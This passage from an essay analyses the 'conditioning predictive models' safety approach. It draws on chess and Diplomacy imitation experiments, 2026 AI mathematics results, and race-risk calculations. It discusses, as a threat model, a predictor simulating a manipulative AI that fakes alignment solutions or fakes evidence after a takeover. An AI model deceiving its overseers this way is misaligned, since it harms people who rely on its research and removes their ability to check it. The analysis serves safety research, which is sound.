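The safeguard also restricts how a model works through a problem. Language models can solve harder problems if they write out intermediate steps before answering. Hubinger and colleagues attribute this to careful steps making it more likely that the model is predicting a good reasoner, and to the steps dividing one hard prediction into many easier ones. Both effects remain if the reasoner is human. But once AI systems reason better than people, good reasoning becomes a sign of an AI author, so the operator has to limit the steps, as well as the answer, to what a human could plausibly write.

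The safeguard gives up capability because a model's strengths differ from a person's. Suppose an operator wants to know why a drug trial failed. A human analyst would read a dozen papers closely and do the sums on a calculator. A model might do better by comparing details from thousands of papers and splitting each sum into tiny written steps that no analyst would bother with. If it has to reason as the analyst would, it loses both advantages.

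Hubinger and colleagues consider this a serious problem and suggest two partial remedies. The operator could describe a person whose strengths match the model's, but someone who remembers thousands of papers and gets simple sums wrong sounds a lot like an AI. Alternatively, the predicted person's job could be to divide the problem into pieces that suit an AI. This keeps the author human but puts an AI into the predicted world. The second remedy probably has less of a downside now than it did in 2023, since so many real authors use AI tools that such a person no longer seems strange. But anything the AI sends back to the predicted person would again be AI text.

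Hubinger and colleagues are less worried about two other possible drawbacks. A predictor might seem to lack the long-term planning of a system trained as an agent, but the people it imitates can make long-term plans too. A predictor also uses some of its capacity on trivia, such as which of two synonyms an author will choose. The researchers expect this to matter less as models improve, because trivia is easier to learn than substance. An operator can also specify the format and tone in the prompt, which leaves the model less trivia to predict.

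### Chess models that outplay their teachers

Experiments with games give some idea of how much strength a system can gain while staying close to human behaviour. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to predict the moves in human chess games from Lichess. They trained each model only on games by players below a certain rating, and gave it no ratings. They then estimated each model's rating from 300 games against Stockfish.

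The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, but the model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

The gains depended on a low *temperature*, a setting that controls how often a model picks something other than its most probable option. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in a position, and the other 60% divide evenly among six blunders. At the normal temperature, the model copies these proportions and blunders 60% of the time. At a very low temperature, it nearly always plays the most common move, which is the best one, as if the players had voted. Zhang and colleagues prove that in a simplified setting, a model at the normal temperature can't beat the best of the players it learned from.

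Most of the benefit came from a small share of positions. A low temperature raised the model's estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. Voting also works only if the voters make different mistakes. Players rated up to 1500 chose less varied moves than weaker players, which may explain why the third model didn't improve on them. The researchers say that a player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random errors, but that the difference between 1500 and 2000 players is more than random errors.

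This is good news for the safeguard, because the models played moves that people commonly play and still beat everyone in their data. An operator might similarly get a critique with fewer slips than any single reviewer would make. But Zhang and colleagues stress that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this effect *skill denoising* and distinguishes it from *skill selection* and *skill generalisation*. A group of experts could achieve the first two by removing one another's slips and letting each member answer the questions they know best, so neither need take a model past the max human level. Skill generalisation might take it further, because it means using what the experts know to do something none of them could.

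The safeguard may also be less reliable for long texts. A chess player rated 1000 might plausibly make any one of the moves in a game without blunders, but would very rarely play the whole game that way. Karvonen's chess models estimated a player's skill from earlier moves, so a language model that always makes the best human choice may predict an increasingly skilled author as the text goes on. In a field where the best authors are AI systems, it could end up predicting one of them.

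### Diplomacy agents that stay close to human play

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They reveal their orders simultaneously, and a player can rarely win without help from others. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they can cooperate only through their moves.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, trained an agent called Diplodocus by having it play against itself. They rewarded good results but subtracted a KL penalty for departing from a model of human play. They then ran 200 games, each with one AI agent and six people. The 62 participants knew one player was an AI but not which one. The table shows some results for players with at least five games.

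| Player | Use of human play in training | Average score | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Stronger penalty | 27% | 181 |
| Highest-rated human | | 25% | 162 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Weaker penalty for some simulated players | 26% | 152 |
| BRBot | Learned to beat imitations of humans | 23% | 119 |
| DORA | None | 13% | −20 |

Seven equal players would each average about 14%. DORA, which learned without any human data, had already surpassed people at a two-player version of Diplomacy, but it finished 32nd of 43 when it played against six people. In a separate comparison during training, DORA's play became less human-like, while Diplodocus-High became stronger and remained good at predicting people's moves in about 630 other games. The researchers caution that the margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best humans, or clearly better than BRBot.

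The result shows that staying close to human behaviour can make a system stronger, at least when success depends on cooperating with people. Success in chess and Go doesn't depend on this, and systems that learned those games entirely from self-play have done extremely well. Alignment research resembles both kinds of task. Colleagues have to understand a researcher's argument before they can use it, but whether a safety test works doesn't depend on human conventions.

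Diplodocus is also only a loose model for the safeguard. It assumed that the other players stayed close to human play to varying degrees, but after the first turn it chose its own moves with the weakest penalty in that range for departing from human play. So its strength came from searching for good moves as well as from imitation. Bakhtin and colleagues note that pure imitators often play worse than the people they imitate in chess, Go and Diplomacy. The chess results of Zhang and colleagues are compatible with this, because a vote can remove the careless mistakes common in weak play but probably can't replace strong players' calculation. An operator who limits a model to predicting experts may therefore get less than expert work, well before the max human ceiling matters.

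### Have models already passed the ceiling in mathematics?

Research mathematics now offers a test of the hope that Hubinger and colleagues expressed in 2023. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that its model Astra had solved ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, each open for at least ten years. Quartz (2026) reported that all ten proofs came with complete versions in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. In September, OpenAI claimed that an unreleased model had solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the motion of fluids that carries a $1 million prize. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, the model took 88 hours to produce the solution, and formalising and checking it took another 17.

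On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the unreleased model about 4,000 problems. The average result took as much computing power as ChatGPT Pro uses in about three hours of thinking.

Nobody has independently confirmed most of these results. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and revised 14 others. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a version in Lean. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the work to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

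Even if every proof is correct, it isn't obvious that any of them exceeds what a group of experts could do in five years. A problem can stay open for decades because few people work on it. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions, because they were so specific or went against what experts believed. Twenty specialists with five free years might have solved many of these questions.

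The Navier–Stokes problem has had far more attention, but two mathematicians were already working on it when OpenAI announced its solution. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that they allege the company accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies. Whoever is right, their work suggests that the problem may have been within human reach. The best candidates for work above the ceiling are claims about other famous problems that experts have studied intensively, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in theoretical computer science and an answer to a question about operator algebras open since the 1940s. But Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* notes that the collection solves none of the five Millennium Prize problems that remain open.

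It is harder to say whether the collection as a whole falls within the max human level, because Hubinger and colleagues don't say how many people that level allows. To produce 372 groups of results in five years, a team would have to finish one every five days, across many fields. Twenty people couldn't do this, but several thousand mathematicians with no other duties perhaps could.

The model's prediction also depends on who probably did the work, not just on whether humans could have done it. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that an AI model generated the arguments and that claiming human authorship would misrepresent this. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) adds that Anthropic and Google have also reported advances. A model that learns this from its training data has good reason to attribute a new proof of an old problem to an AI, just as a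 well-informed observer in 2022 attributed very strong chess to a computer. The likely author would be an ordinary AI system, not a hostile one, but the request would still fail the strict form of the safeguard, even if a human team could have produced the proof.

Mathematics is also where an operator can exceed the ceiling with the least danger, because a computer-checked proof is valid whoever wrote it. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what its title claims, and more than half of the main results had no such check. The papers can also be hard to read. A mathematician writing in Information Age describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. An accurate prediction of a human paper would usually be written for human readers, which helps in fields where a reader's understanding is the only check.

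These results make the hope from 2023 look doubtful in mathematics, but they don't show that the same models outperform groups of experts at designing experiments or judging informal arguments. Hubinger and colleagues drew ability as a single rising line, but abilities are uneven enough that an operator has to consider the ceiling separately for each kind of task.

### Three ways to fail

Giving up capability could itself be dangerous if it delays work that would prevent a catastrophe. Hubinger and colleagues summarise the approach of *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* as three risks:

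- *Timeout risk*: the operator does too little, and somebody else causes a catastrophe first.
- *Simulation risk*: the operator asks for too much, and the model predicts a manipulative AI.
- *Other harm*: the operator causes a catastrophe in another way, for example by acting on flawed research that the model correctly predicted a human would write.

Asking a model for less reduces simulation risk but increases timeout risk. Similarly, removing text about AI from the training data makes the model less suspicious but also less capable. The post argues that operators should shift risk from large categories to small ones. Simulation risk was very small when the post appeared in 2022, because nobody was yet using models in this way, so the post suggests that operators could accept more of it to reduce larger risks.

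To see when this pays off, suppose people have a plan for solving alignment with probability *c* of success. They can carry out the plan themselves, or ask a model to predict a world where it succeeded and copy the solution. Let *n* be the probability that the model gives to a world without a manipulative AI. If such an AI would always fake success, Bayes' rule gives:

chance that the predicted solution is human = *n* × *c* ÷ (*n* × *c* + 1 − *n*)

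If the plan's chance of success, *c*, is 10% and *n* is 99%, the predicted solution has a 91% chance of being human. That chance falls to 47% if *n* is 90%, and to 9% if *n* is 50%, which is worse than carrying out the plan. Prediction is better only if *n* is greater than 1 ÷ (2 − *c*). A plan with a 90% chance of success needs *n* above about 91%, so prediction helps most when the plan is unlikely to succeed and the model assigns a low probability to a hidden AI.

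Predicting people who solve a problem could be better than solving it, partly because the predicted people only have to write the solution down. For example, researchers who survive a predicted nuclear war might never be able to use their own discovery, but the operator could. But the operator can get a treaty that the predicted world has signed, or the judgement that its researchers have developed, only as far as somebody there could put it into words.

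The formula also assumes that any human solution works, which leaves out the third risk. If only 70% of the human solutions worked, the 91% in the example would drop to 64%.

### How much risk is extra time worth?

*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* also gives an example in which people expect to solve alignment in 35 years and expect artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) in 25. Each estimate follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of five years. If the two dates are independent, alignment comes first only about 8% of the time.

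The table extends this example to cases where predicted research brings the solution sooner. The last column gives the highest additional risk of a malign output worth accepting for each further five years saved.

| Years saved | Chance that alignment comes first | Highest risk worth taking for the last five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | |
| 5 | 24% | 67% |
| 10 | 50% | 52% |
| 15 | 76% | 34% |
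| 20 | 92% | 17% |

For instance, saving 15 years instead of 10 raises the chance from 50% to 76%. A 34% risk of disaster would cut it back to 50%.

On these numbers, a strict limit on requests looks sensible only for developers who expect to win the race. But the calculation is troubling, because it implies that a pessimistic developer should accept a two-in-three chance of disaster in return for five years. Anyone pessimistic enough about their rivals could use it to justify almost any request. It also assumes that missing the deadline means certain disaster, and small changes in the forecasts change the answer a lot.

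Hubinger and colleagues expect powerful predictive models to shorten the time until more dangerous systems arrive, because other people will use the models to advance AI. If those systems arrived five years sooner, that would cancel out five years of time saved.

### What if rivals ask for more?

A developer who accepts the limit can't make others accept it. Hubinger and colleagues expect rivals to copy a successful developer's type of model but not its caution, because training a different type would be expensive and risky, while trying a reckless prompt costs almost nothing. Even at a careful company, an employee might ask about their great-grandchildren out of curiosity, or look up share prices for the year they plan to retire. Either question could lead the model to predict a future full of powerful AI systems.

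Suppose ten developers have equally capable models, and each runs an independent 5% risk of releasing a disastrous output. The chance of at least one disaster is 40%. If one developer eliminates its own risk, the chance is still 37%, so caution alone achieves little. A careful developer also has to use its safe outputs to change the outcome for everyone before the others catch up. Hubinger and colleagues call this one of the largest difficulties with their approach.

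Alignment research is the use they discuss most, but they suggest others that don't require a superhuman author. A developer could ask a model what the world will look like after the release of a new AI system. A prediction that things will go well would be worthless, because a system that had taken over might fake the evidence. A prediction of disaster would be more believable and might persuade the system's makers to hold it back. A model could also help find arguments that convince rival companies to slow down or work together, although the developer would first need to be sure the arguments were true.

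When a developer does something strange on a model's advice, the event leaves traces that later models may treat as slight evidence of a manipulative AI. Each such action therefore reduces how strange later requests can safely be. For this reason, Hubinger and colleagues recommend a few reasonable actions with broad effects over many narrow ones.

### Does alignment research fit under the ceiling?

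The case for accepting the limit depends heavily on whether research within it is enough to make stronger models safe. Humans have done the field's research so far, and much of it consists of experiments, code and criticism that a model could plausibly attribute to a person. Anthropic's April 2026 project, in which AI agents designed the experiments, suggests that useful work can be automated without asking for a historic breakthrough. But those agents were AI characters, so the project doesn't show that a model restricted to predicting humans would do the work equally well.

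Hubinger and colleagues set a demanding condition for success. There must be a task that would substantially reduce the danger from AI, and that the best human groups could do but a model of average human ability couldn't. If alignment would take people fifty years, no single safe request can produce the whole solution. An operator also can't get there by requesting five years of work ten times and feeding each result into the next request, because each round makes a human author less likely.

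Asking a model how to condition predictive models may be safer than asking it to solve alignment. Hubinger and colleagues point out that humans are less unlikely to make progress on this narrower question, so the model is more likely to predict a human author for the answer. The predicted researchers might conclude that no safe method exists for powerful tasks. Learning this early would be valuable, but a developer that had relied on finding such a method would have wasted its lead over less careful rivals.

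### When is the limit worth its price?

The best argument for the limit is that much of the ability it gives up would be hard to use anyway. If nobody can check a superhuman argument that a new AI system is safe, nobody can tell whether it is brilliant or manipulative. A developer who asks for the work of good human researchers gives up the brilliant argument but gets work that readers have some experience of judging. That work can still be valuable because a model can produce it quickly and in quantity.

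The best argument against the limit is that a developer who follows it gives up real capability for a less certain protection. The limit protects only if the model is a predictor that would otherwise infer a hostile author, which is uncertain for modern assistants. The operator also has to understand what a prompt conditions the model on. An operator who just changes the wording until the answers look better is selecting for impressive answers, much as reinforcement learning would, and may lose the protection without noticing.

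These arguments support applying the limit to some tasks and not others. A company that applied it to all its products would probably lose customers to rivals, and would gain little safety from refusing proofs that a computer can verify. It could more easily accept the limit for the small share of its work where errors are hard to detect and potentially catastrophic, such as deciding how to train its next model or whether a safety test is sound. For example, an operator could let a model search for a proof by any method, provided that Lean checks the result, but limit reviews of safety tests to what a named human specialist might write.
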